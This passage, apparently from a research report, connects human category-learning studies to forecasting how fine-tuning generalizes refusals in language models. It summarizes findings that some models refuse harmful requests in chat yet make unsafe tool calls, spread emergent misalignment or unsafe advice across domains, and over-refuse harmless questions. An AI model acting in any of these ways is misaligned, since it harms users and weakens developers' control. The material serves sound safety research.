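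A model that stores examples predicts the opposite. The item 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A and from no member of B, whereas 1110 differs by one feature from one other member of A and two members of B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the invented figure used earlier for the six category types, the model classifies 1010 correctly 85% of the time and 1110 71% of the time. People found 1010 easier to learn, as this model predicts.

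By 2000 researchers had used this structure in at least 30 studies, with materials ranging from geometric shapes to yearbook photographs and drawings of rocket ships. Critics objected that it favours memorizing, because it has few items and its two categories overlap so much. People who can't find a good rule can memorize all nine items instead.

### Rules with exceptions

Rules can also explain much of the 5-4 data. In 1994 Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley published RULEX (short for "rule plus exception"), a model in which a simulated learner first looks for a rule based on one feature. If no such rule works perfectly, the learner can use one that usually works and memorize some of the exceptions. In the 5-4 task, either the first or the third feature alone sorts seven of the nine items correctly.

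When researchers average the answers of people who use different rules, those people can seem to be judging by similarity. Take the new item 1001. Someone who goes by the first feature puts it in A, and someone who goes by the third puts it in B. If half the participants use each rule, 50% of the answers are A. The stored-example calculation above gives 60%, which is hard to distinguish from 50% in a small experiment. Researchers therefore have to look at each person's answers to several new items. Averaging caused the same problem in the coloured-circle task, where it hid the fact that individual pigeons had learned quite different things.

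Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) give a more subjective reason for the renewed interest in rules at the time, which is that people have a strong impression of forming them. That impression is weak evidence that people use rules, since they can be wrong about how they reach a judgement.

A better test uses cases outside the range of the training examples, but distance alone is not enough. Suppose that items differ only in height, and that the learner has stored one member of A at height 5 and one member of B at height 4. For a new item at height 5 + z, the exponential law and the choice rule give

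P(A) = e^(−cz) / (e^(−cz) + e^(−c(z + 1))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c))

The distance z cancels out because both similarities shrink by the same factor as the item gets taller, so a learner that relies on stored examples will keep choosing A however tall the item is. As in the earlier worked example, a fine-tuned model's new behaviour can still fade with distance if it competes with an old habit that is equally strong everywhere.

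In 1998 Michael Erickson and Kruschke avoided this problem by training people on items that mostly followed a rule about one dimension, with a few exceptions. They then tested people on new items that were outside the trained range and closest to an exception. Judging by similarity would have put these items in the exception's category, but people tended to follow the rule.

Erickson and Kruschke explained this with a mixed model called ATRIUM, which contains a rule module and a version of ALCOVE, Kruschke's earlier network of stored examples. A third part learns how much to trust each module for a given item:

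P(A) = g × P_examples(A) + (1 − g) × P_rule(A)

The weight on stored examples, g, can be high for a known exception and low elsewhere. Suppose the rule module gives A a probability of 95% for both a known exception and a new item near it. At the exception, g is 0.9 and the stored examples give A only 5%, so the combined probability is 14%. At the new item, g is 0.1 and the stored examples give A 20%, so the combined probability is 88%. These invented figures show how a learner can memorize an exception without extending it to similar cases.

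Researchers who think people categorize by comparing new items with stored examples have tried to reproduce this behaviour with modified models. In *Rule-based extrapolation*, Denton, Kruschke and Erickson (2008) still considered it a challenge for models that use examples alone. This is a reason for developers to test a fine-tuned model on cases similar to the exceptions in its training data. If a model learns to refuse questions about explosives except in one history lesson, developers can see how far the exception spreads by sending requests that resemble the lesson but ask for instructions.

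### Practice and the pull of similarity

The answer can also change as learning continues. Mark Johansen and Palmeri tracked individual learners in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002). Early on, people generalized by a single useful dimension, as if following a simple rule. Later they attended to several dimensions, and their answers fitted a model of stored examples better. Johansen and Palmeri warn that a change in the information people use doesn't prove that one mental system has replaced another.

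Kruschke's ALCOVE simulation showed roughly the opposite order, learning frequent exceptions before the rule. The human result is stronger evidence about people, but neither result shows what happens during fine-tuning. Developers can find out by saving copies of a model at several points in training and testing each one.

*Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* concludes that people use rules when items are easily confused and stored examples when items are distinct. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues argue in *Individual differences in learning and transfer* that some people concentrate on individual examples while others look for an underlying pattern, and that their answers outside the trained range show which approach they took.

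People still use similarity when they are given the rule. In 1991 Scott Allen and Lee Brooks gave people a rule for sorting imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three listed features. The rule always worked, but people made many more mistakes on a new animal when it closely resembled a training animal from the other category.

Later experiments by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues used an easier rule and made similarity irrelevant to the right answer. In the procedure described in *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017), participants learned that an item belonged to the category only if it had a cross in the centre, a curly line at the top and upside-down triangles at the sides. They studied 12 examples, three times each, and then judged 96 new items. Half of the new items shared irrelevant features with some of the examples.

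Participants made mistakes on only 5% to 9% of the items, so they were clearly using the rule. Yet they were faster to accept an item that followed the rule if it also resembled the examples. In a version with feedback after every answer, they made fewer mistakes, but similarity affected their speed more.

Brumby and Hahn tried to reproduce this with a computer model that chose between RULEX and a system of stored examples on each trial. When the model used only the rule, it made about two mistakes in the whole test, and similarity sped up its answers by 5 milliseconds. When it used only stored examples, similarity sped up its answers by 199 milliseconds, but it got about half the items wrong. Without feedback, a mixture of the two could match the human results. With feedback, the model learned to avoid the unreliable examples, so its similarity effect shrank, while the human participants'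 effect did not.

This suggests that a model may still be influenced by resemblance to its training examples after a developer has given it a rule. Where a person would answer more slowly, a language model might give the same answer with lower probability. A developer could compare the probability of refusal for two requests that break the same rule, only one of which resembles harmless training examples. A lower probability for that request would show the influence of similarity, even if the model usually refuses both.

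### Three training sets and one test

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) turns the psychologists' question into a test for machines. The test separates two easily confused tendencies, a preference for one feature over another and a preference for using few features or many.

In their illustration, green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. Separate copies of the learner train on different sets of objects, and each then has to name a green circle, which none of them saw in training.

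| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | Rule based on colour | Similarity on both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Not determined by the data | No clear preference |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple circles and purple diamonds | Dax | No clear preference |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well. A learner that calls the green circle a dax prefers colour, and one that calls it a fep prefers shape. Neither answer shows whether the learner follows a rule, since a rule could use either feature.

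The zero-shot condition is a baseline. All the training objects are diamonds, so only colour distinguishes the daxes from the feps. A learner should call the green circle a dax whether the learner follows a colour rule or compares the circle with its examples, because the circle shares a colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps. A learner that fails here either has not learned the colour distinction or cannot apply it to a new shape.

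The partial-exposure condition adds purple circles. They fit the colour rule, so a learner that follows the rule has no reason to change its answer about the green circle. But for a learner that uses overall similarity, the green circle now matches the daxes in colour and some of the feps in shape.

Dasgupta and colleagues turn the results into two scores:

feature preference = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

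exemplar tendency = accuracy under zero shot − accuracy under partial exposure

The first measure ranges from −0.5, when the learner always relies on the irrelevant feature, to 0.5, when it always relies on the relevant one. The second is zero for a learner that follows the rule and rises as the purple circles hurt its performance more.

A "rule" here means only that the learner relies on as few features as the data allow. A model of stored examples that put all its weight on colour would also score zero, so the test can't show how a network stores what it has learned. This limit matters less for a forecast, because both kinds of learner would give green circles the same name.

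### What the networks did

The researchers first checked the scores on simple points in a plane, where neither feature was easier to learn. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an exemplar tendency of zero, while a method that compares new points with training points had a high exemplar tendency. Small neural networks fell in between, and larger ones scored higher than the smallest.

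They then trained a small text network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". The test reviews combined "film" with a sentiment it had not accompanied in training. Accuracy was 84% when the word was absent from the training reviews, but 30.1% when it had appeared in training reviews of the opposite sentiment. The exemplar tendency was therefore 0.54. Under cue conflict, accuracy was 19.7%, so the network also relied much more on the word than on the sentiment, presumably because a single word is easier to detect.

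Feature preference and exemplar tendency can occur together, and one may inflate the other. Dasgupta and colleagues examined this with photographs of faces, using six pairs of features and image networks of many sizes. Networks had a higher exemplar tendency when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn, but some tendency remained when the two features were equally easy. Another mixture of photographs with the same correlation between the features did not produce this effect, so sensitivity to the correlation can't explain it.

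In the face experiments, removing some of the training data made a network better at classifying blond men. When the team trained a network to recognize men without any photographs of blond men, it later classified 60% of them correctly. When the team also removed the photographs of blond women, the figure rose to 75%. Those photographs were labelled accurately and fitted a rule based on sex, but the network apparently learned from them to associate blond hair with women.

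In 2022 Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that standard neural networks were exemplar-based. They tested no large language models, so the conclusion is now mainly of historical interest. Their protocol is still useful because it needs only a model's answers, and a developer can apply it to any two features.

### A version for refusals

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests on any topic. Harm then corresponds to colour, and topic to shape. The developer would fine-tune three copies of the model and test each on harmful finance requests, such as a request for help defrauding a pensioner.

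| Condition | Requests the model learns to refuse | Requests the model learns to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Harmful chemistry | Harmless finance |
| Zero shot | Harmful chemistry | Harmless chemistry |
| Partial exposure | Harmful chemistry | Harmless chemistry and harmless finance |

In an invented example, the three copies refuse 70%, 90% and 60% of the test requests, which gives a feature preference of 0.20 in favour of harm and an exemplar tendency of 0.30. The developer would conclude that the model relies more on harm than on topic, but that harmless finance requests still make it more likely to answer harmful ones.

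The partial-exposure condition resembles ordinary practice, because developers add harmless requests to stop a model from refusing too much. The Rescorla–Wagner equation predicts that the harmless finance requests will do no damage, since the harmless chemistry requests already ensure that refusal is associated only with harm. Dasgupta's linear classifier matched this prediction, but the text and image networks did not. If a model shows an exemplar tendency, the most direct remedy is to add the missing combination, harmful finance requests paired with refusals.

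A chat model already refuses many harmful requests, so all three copies might refuse everything. The developer could instead choose a new kind of refusal, such as declining to say which of two companies is better, and check first that the original model doesn't already do it. Each training set should contain the same number of examples, half of them refusals, as in Dasgupta's design. Repeating the experiment with other topics would show whether the result is specific to finance.

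### Learning in weights and in context

A language model can learn from examples in two ways. Fine-tuning changes its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and relies on examples in the prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used the partial-exposure test to compare the two in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

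They first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items with two equally learnable features. When the networks learned the labels in their weights, they followed the simplest rule completely. When the labelled examples were in the context, the networks split their choices equally between the two labels that similarity would suggest.

The researchers then gave a language model with 70 billion parameters a similar task in its prompt, using words for colours and shapes as the examples and nonsense words as the labels. Because the model relied more on colour than on shape from the start, they compared its answers with those in a control condition like cue conflict. In partial exposure, it relied on whichever feature predicted the label more than it did in the control, so its in-context learning was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters did this less, and one with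 1 billion hardly did it at all.

Dasgupta's networks relied on similarity when they learned through their weights, while Chan's small transformers followed rules. Differences in the networks' designs and the materials may explain this. Dasgupta's reviews and photographs often had one feature that was much easier to learn, whereas Chan and colleagues made their features equally easy. That difference in difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because some of Dasgupta's small networks showed an exemplar tendency even on the simple points.

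Differences in training may explain more directly why small transformers and large language models generalize differently from examples in context. Chan and colleagues trained another small transformer on sequences that could only be solved with a rule, and it then used rules in context, as large language models do. They suggest that ordinary language contains many rule-like patterns, which large models pick up in training. So the same kind of network can rely on either similarity or rules, depending on its earlier training.

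Neither study tested fine-tuning on a pretrained language model, the case a developer needs to predict. Chan and colleagues left it out because they would have had to control the training data and retrain the model on a large scale.

### When fine-tuning generalizes less than a prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, mainly in Google's large pretrained model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model invented facts by one method or the other and tested whether it could draw conclusions from them.

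One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that began with the name, the model almost never picked the right name when it saw only the description. With the same sentences in its prompt instead, it was nearly always right. Putting the facts in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning for reversed comparisons between nonsense creatures and for simple syllogisms, such as concluding that all troff are yomp because all troff are glon and all glon are yomp.

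The advantage was smaller in a richer set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with nonsense names. Fine-tuning alone allowed some reversals there, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. When the training data said only which larger category a category belonged to, both methods did poorly.

Lampinen's result need not contradict the finding that small transformers followed rules only when they learned through their weights. A network could perfectly pick the simplest feature that separates two categories and still fail to turn a sentence around, because these are different skills. Pretraining had also already made Lampinen's model good at using its context.

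The result means that a developer can't forecast the effect of fine-tuning just by putting the training examples in a prompt and seeing how the model generalizes. The model may generalize more flexibly from the prompt than it would after fine-tuning.

Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by asking a language model to write out conclusions that followed from the training documents and adding these to the fine-tuning data. This greatly improved performance, in many cases beyond that of in-context learning. Developers could do something similar with a value by asking a model to work out what a principle implies in unfamiliar cases and training on the results. This would extend the approach of adding explanations to a model spec, but the experiment used only invented facts and procedures.

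### Stating a rule and using it

Another way to discover a model's rule might be to ask for it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested this with 112 rules about coloured shapes. The prompts contained labelled examples, from which the models had to work out which objects a nonsense word described. Thirty-four of the rules used only words such as "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 also compared objects within a group, as in "the largest blue object".

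For the simpler rules, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, labelled 98.7% of the later objects correctly, and people labelled 93.2% correctly. For the comparative rules, it scored 73.7% and people scored 79.2%. In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling the next objects. For the simpler rules, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases, and never for the comparative rules.

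A wrong rule could still fit most of the examples. When the true rule was "blue or green", GPT-4's version covered green objects and blue triangles and rectangles but left out blue circles, and it still fitted 95% of the labels the model had seen. A developer who asks a fine-tuned model to describe its own policy could get a description that matches most of the training data but fails on one combination of features. Such a description is useful for choosing test cases, though it is a poor substitute for testing the model.

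### People's rules are simpler than they should be

Two newer models of human learning suggest that whether a learner relies on rules or examples depends on the kinds of problems it expects. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent about 10,000 realistic classification problems, such as deciding whether a food is healthy from its salt, fat and protein. In most of these problems, only a few features mattered much. They then trained a transformer to solve such problems from examples in its context.

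The trained network behaved much like people on tasks it had not trained on. Shepard's six types of category had the same order of difficulty for the network as for people. In a longer task, both relied more on stored examples as they gained experience. Another task was the size of the 5-4 task, with nine training items and seven new ones. For six of the new items, the network usually chose the same category as people did, and it showed no clear preference on the seventh. A similar network trained on problems from a hand-designed formula matched people less well. So a single network can show both the rule-like and the example-like sides of human learning without a separate module for each.

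Lake, Jagadish and Jiang described a different combination in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (August 2026). They trained a network to imitate a Bayesian learner that considers many possible rules, then fine-tuned the network on people's answers. The hybrid predicted new human answers better than the Bayesian learner alone or a network trained only on human data. This held for number concepts, Shepard's categories and nearly the same set of logical rules that Loo and colleagues used.

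The corrections that the network learned from human answers show that people favoured simpler rules than the Bayesian learner did. When the true rule was "the largest blue object", some people also accepted a blue object that wasn't the largest. When told that a hidden program had produced 66 and 78, the Bayesian learner gave a probability of 53% to multiples of six and 5% to even numbers. The hybrid's predictions were closer to people's answers and corresponded to a probability of 46% for even numbers.

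If fine-tuned models share this preference, a developer should list the simpler rules that nearly fit the data and test whether the model follows any of them instead. A model trained to refuse requests for private information about a named person might refuse any request that names someone. Asking it about a prime minister's voting record would reveal the mistake.

### Looking for rules in value experiments

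None of the experiments in this section taught a value. Most used artificial categories, though Dasgupta and colleagues also used film reviews and faces, and Lampinen and colleagues used invented facts. Experiments on traits in language models offer only indirect evidence, some of it for rules and some for similarity. The Qwen model that replied in German only to Michael behaved as if it followed a rule about a name. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment weakened gradually as the task and topic changed, which looks more like generalization by similarity to the training examples.

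Averages can mislead here, as they did in the 5-4 task. Suppose a model admits uncertainty in 40% of its answers to legal questions. It might have a 40% chance of doing so on every question, as similarity would predict if all the questions were equally far from the training examples. Or it might follow a rule and always admit uncertainty on the 40% of questions that meet the rule's condition, and never on the rest.

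To tell whether a model is following a rule or relying on similarity to its training examples, a developer can ask it each question ten times. If its answers to the same question vary, similarity is the better guess. If most questions get the same response every time, the developer can look for a condition that separates the questions where the model admits uncertainty from those where it doesn't, then write new questions that meet the condition but otherwise look nothing like the training examples. A model that follows the rule should still admit uncertainty on these new questions.

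## Putting a forecast together and testing it

A developer can combine the steps described so far into a single forecast. In an invented example, the developer wants a model to decline requests for medical advice that would be unsafe to follow, such as how to stop taking insulin without seeing a doctor. The fine-tuning data contain only chat conversations. The developer has to forecast how the model will behave in three situations missing from the data: requests in chat for unsafe home-repair advice, unsafe medical tasks that the model would carry out with tools, and safe medical questions.

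### What the training data leave open

Suppose the data contain 2,000 requests for unsafe medical advice, each followed by a refusal that mentions the risk of injury. Another 2,000 harmless requests, on subjects such as cooking and travel, get ordinary answers. Every conversation has the same neutral system prompt.

The developer first tests the original model. It declines 10% of unsafe requests about medicine, the same share of those about home repair, and 1% of safe medical questions. A developer can't infer these rates from a model's specialty. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, which made some models safer and others less safe.

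The harmless conversations show that most chat requests should be answered. But in the data, the unsafe requests are exactly the medical ones, so the model could learn to refuse requests because they are unsafe, because they are medical, or both. What it learns could also apply only to what it writes in chat.

| Possible lesson | Unsafe home repair in chat | Unsafe medical task with tools | Safe medical question |
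|---|---|---|---|
| Decline anything that could injure someone | Declines | Declines | Answers |
| Decline medical requests | Answers | Declines | Declines |
| Write a refusal when a chat request is dangerous | Declines | Carries out the task | Answers |

The developer expects the model to learn a mixture of lessons, with danger weighted most heavily, because chat models already tend to refuse harmful requests and the reason stated in the refusals is injury. The developer ignores the size principle, which would favour the medical lesson but fits existing fine-tuning results badly.

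### Unsafe home repairs

Only the topic changes here. Changing the topic alone gave a similarity of about 0.56 in the rough estimate from Askin and colleagues' data. If the fine-tuned model declines 90% of new unsafe medical requests, the odds of declining are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.56 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or 83%, for unsafe home repair requests. This assumes that refusals spread the same way misalignment does and that home repair is as close to medicine as finance is.

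Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, provide more direct evidence about refusals. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that answered almost any harmful request. They fine-tuned copies on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to harmful requests of one kind, involving either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised the safe answers to follow one of four sets of principles, three of them based on ethical theories.

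The share of harmful answers on a general safety test fell from 92.1% to 18.5–35.8% after training on harassment, and to 9.5–19.4% after training on illegal acts. For a stricter test, the team removed any training example that also belonged to a chosen second category. Models trained on harassment then safely answered 56–68% of requests about chemical and biological harm, up from 2%. Models trained on illegal acts safely answered 71–87% of requests for misinformation, up from 9%.

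Many of those requests are openly malicious, but someone who asks how to replace a socket without switching off the power probably just wants a working socket. The developer therefore lowers the first estimate slightly and predicts that the model will decline 75% of unsafe home-repair requests.

### Medical tasks with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested in five open models whether refusing a request in chat leads to not acting on it when the model has tools. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools that could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or draft a medication plan. They used fixed rules to mark a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or left out a required approval.

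Among harmful requests that the models refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had already found in *Mind the GAP* that models can refuse in text but behave differently with tools. A high refusal rate in chat was little evidence of safe tool use. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful chat requests but had the largest gap between chat and tool use. Command R 7B had the smallest, partly because it made tool calls on only 11% of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe.

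With a neutral system prompt like the developer's, the rates for the five models ranged from 8% to 63% and averaged 32%. The developer predicts 30%. This assumes that the new refusals are like the ones these models already had, and that medicine is like the average of the study's four fields (medicine, finance, education and law). The prediction also depends on the system prompt, since explicit safety reminders narrowed the gap in all five models. Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of requests when they added tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

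### Safe medical questions

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied how training on refusals makes a model decline harmless requests. They removed only the harmful part from harmful training requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then reworded the harmless versions in three stages, each less like the original.

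The team fine-tuned a Llama 3 model that had already had most of its refusals removed. When harmless examples were given most of the weight in training, the model refused 71% of the closest harmless requests, up from 4%. The rate fell to 64% at the second stage of rewording and 45% at the third. These rates form a generalization gradient for refusals that falls quite slowly.

The choice of harmless examples greatly affected how often the model declined everyday requests. It declined 57% of one set of these requests when the harmless data was about 22,000 general instructions, but 21% when the data was only 248 harmless versions of the harmful training requests. With the smaller set, though, the share of harmful requests that got past the model on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

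None of the developer's harmless examples is medical, so they resemble the general instructions. The developer predicts that the model will decline 50% of safe medical questions that closely resemble the training requests and 25% of other safe medical questions. Both figures are lower than Xue's results suggest, because the developer assumes that an ordinary chat model is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones than a model that has lost its refusals.

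A second version of the forecast assumes the developer adds 250 safe medical questions with normal answers. The two rates should fall to about 15% and 5%. Refusals about home repair should rise slightly, because medicine would no longer predict refusal and the model would learn a stronger link between danger and refusal. Predicting both changes makes the theory easier to refute.

### Writing the forecast down

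The developer needs to date the forecast and fix its form before anyone tests the model, because afterwards almost any result could fit at least one of the three lessons in the first table. The developer expects the result to fall within the ranges below four times out of five.

| Test | Original model | Forecast | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines new unsafe medical requests in chat | 10% | 90% | 85–95% | Training succeeds |
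| Declines unsafe home-repair requests in chat | 10% | 75% | 55–90% | Danger gets more credit than medicine |
| Makes an unsafe tool call on medical requests it declines in chat | Not applicable | 30% | 10–60% | New refusals carry over to tools as existing ones do |
| Declines safe medical questions close to the training requests | 1% | 50% | 30–70% | No matched safe questions in training |
| Declines other safe medical questions | 1% | 25% | 10–45% | Refusals weaken gradually with distance |

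The record should also contain the test questions, the system prompt, the number of answers per question, the scoring instructions, and the rule for handling incoherent answers. A developer who chooses any of these after seeing the results can easily make a poor forecast look good.

### The probit line

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Olina Mukherjee and colleagues, November 2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait inside and outside the training domain. After a probit transform, the two rates lie near a straight line, which can be used to turn a rough forecast into a calibrated one.

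The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 16% is about −1. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 85%. If Φ⁻¹ stands for the probit, the line is

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

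Here α is the intercept and β is the slope. A simple model could produce such a line. Suppose training pushes the model towards the trait, and each prompt has a threshold that the push must exceed. If the thresholds follow a bell curve in each domain, and a fixed fraction of the push carries over to the new domain, the two probits fall on a straight line. The slope is lower when less of the push carries over or when thresholds vary more in the new domain.

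Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models: Qwen2.5 (14B and 7B parameters), Llama 3 (8B), OLMo 3 (7B) and Falcon Mamba (7B). They studied two traits. For unsafe advice, they trained the models on questions about either medicine or extreme sports and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sport.

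They varied the training settings to get many different in-domain rates, then for each pair of domains fitted one line through the results from all five models. In the main set of 14 pairs, every line had an R squared of at least 0.9.

Predicting a new model is harder. When the team left one model out, fitted the line to the other four and predicted the missing one, the median R squared was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice had a negative R squared, which means the prediction was worse than using the left-out model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, but the median R squared values differ more because R squared also depends on how much the rates vary.

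### Calibrating the home-repair forecast

To use this method, the developer would first fine-tune several other models on the same medical data with different learning rates. They would measure how often each model declines unsafe medical and home-repair requests, then fit the line to those rates. Next, they would fine-tune the intended model, measure only how often it declines unsafe medical requests, and use the line to update the home-repair forecast. They would record this forecast before running the home-repair test.

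Suppose the intercept is −0.5, an invented figure, and the slope is 0.63. The probit of a 90% in-domain rate is 1.28. Multiplying by 0.63 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.31, which corresponds to an out-of-domain rate of 62%. With a slope of 0.37, the result is −0.03, which corresponds to a rate of 49%.

| In-domain rate | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.63 | Out-of-domain rate, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
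| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 70% | 43% | 38% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 64% |

The 62% is within the range the developer wrote down but well below the forecast of 75% and the earlier calculation of 83%. That calculation multiplied the in-domain odds by a fixed similarity, which amounts to assuming a slope close to 1. To match the table's middle column, the similarity would have to fall from 0.45 at an in-domain rate of 50% to 0.18 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%. A similarity measured after weak training would therefore overestimate how far the trait spreads after strong training.

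The fixed similarity works much better for sycophancy, because out-of-domain rates were close to in-domain ones and the slope was therefore near 1. Unsafe advice doesn't follow this pattern, and nobody has yet shown which pattern refusals follow. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only harmful traits, so the developer needs new measurements for refusals and can't reuse a slope from unsafe advice.

The line also depends on the judge, the language model that classifies the answers. When the team scored the same 547,156 answers using two sets of judge instructions, 25.4% were marked unsafe with one set and 4.3% with the other. The lines had similar slopes, but a developer who measured the in-domain rate with one set of instructions and used a line from the other would get a badly wrong forecast.

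### What changes the slope

Most ordinary training choices move a model along the line without changing its slope much. A higher learning rate or longer training may produce more of the trait in both domains. For the larger Qwen model, varying the weight decay, which discourages large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts each update to a small set of numbers, also changed it by at most 0.13. A developer who uses these settings to stop a trait from spreading will mostly weaken it in the training domain too.

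The choice of layers changes the slope. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the team trained only three consecutive layers at a time. The slopes in the example were measured for unsafe advice going from medicine to home repair. The slope was 0.63 when the team trained the first three layers and 0.37 when it trained the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice.

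A lower slope doesn't guarantee less spread, because the intercept may also differ. So the team also matched training runs whose in-domain rates were within two points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. When the trait appeared in at least half of the in-domain answers, the median reduction was 28 points. The choice of layers made almost no difference to the slope for sycophancy.

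Generalization can also depend on the model. When trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The developer in the example wants refusals to spread, so restricting training to the last layers would probably be a mistake, although no one has tested this directly for refusals.

### Designing a fair test

The test should put the dimensions in conflict, as the cue-conflict protocol does. The developer's example has three dimensions: medicine or home repair, safe or unsafe, and chat or tools. Testing all eight combinations separates the effect of danger from that of medicine, and shows whether either effect changes when the model has tools. Safe home-repair questions are easy to forget, but without them the developer can't tell whether the model has learned about danger or refuses more of everything.

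Testing a model only on harmful requests can be misleading. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained a model to refuse, and the success rate of harmful requests fell to zero. A model that refused every request would get the same score, so the study also tested 200 ordinary instructions.

The developer should test the forecast on some dimensions that weren't used to build it. For example, the developer might change the language, make the user a nurse or put the dangerous request at the end of a long conversation. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies the same principle to models and data. It uses results from the 12 weaker of 17 models to predict misalignment in the five most capable, and the fine-tuning datasets in the test are also new. This is close to a developer's real situation, since developers usually most need forecasts for models that are newer and stronger than those with known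 results.

The test also needs contexts that resemble training, because Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment, which appears when the context resembles training. A good trait might likewise appear only in such contexts. The developer should send the same home-repair requests with the system prompt from training, with a different one and with none.

Fine-tuning itself can change a model's answers, regardless of the content of the training data. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences, such as tastes in art. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of their coherent answers to unrelated questions then counted as misaligned, about the same share as some studies report after training on harmful data. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can't separate such changes from the effect of the trained trait.

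Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, deal with this by training a second copy of the model, as a control, on the same prompts with good answers. Their test has 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, and they applied it to eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. The control copies showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. The researchers also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so someone could forecast the overall rate correctly and still be wrong about what the model will do.

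Domingues and colleagues remove test questions that belong to the training domain, and score coherence, ability and refusals separately. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives reasons for these steps. A judge can mistake incoherent text for misalignment, and answers close to the training topic can make a behaviour seem to have spread further than it has. Removing those answers lowered one of the misalignment rates in that paper by about a third.

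### Simple baselines and a noise ceiling

A forecast is useful only if it beats easier ways of guessing. One baseline is to assume that fine-tuning changes nothing outside the training domain. Another is the average result from other models after the same fine-tuning, and *Alignment Forecasting* includes a similar baseline in which those models vote on whether the behaviour will appear. Comparing the wording of the training data and the test questions is also easy, though written definitions did very badly in Liu and colleagues' study of values.

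A developer can also ask a language model for a forecast. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 predicted how fine-tuning for one tendency would affect others. Its best predictions correlated with the results at about 0.35, and telling it to rely on its intuition worked about as well as giving it any specific theory. When the researchers told it to assume that tendencies go together in models as they do in people, the correlation was 0.32. Results from other fine-tuned models were better predictors than any of Claude's forecasts. In this test, human psychology therefore gave some useful information but no clear advantage over Claude's intuition.

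The size of a predicted change should be scored separately from its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts unintended changes before training and, for one model, used about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. In one test it predicted that a behaviour would appear in 23.2% of answers, but it appeared in 63.4%. Baselines that used keywords or meaning predicted 0%. The method gave a useful warning but greatly underestimated how often the behaviour would appear.

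Even a perfect forecast can't match noisy results exactly. The best score it could achieve is called the noise ceiling. If the true refusal rate is 62% and the developer tests 400 independent home-repair requests, chance alone will usually move the measured rate by up to 5 points in either direction, so an error of 3 points wouldn't be evidence against the forecast.

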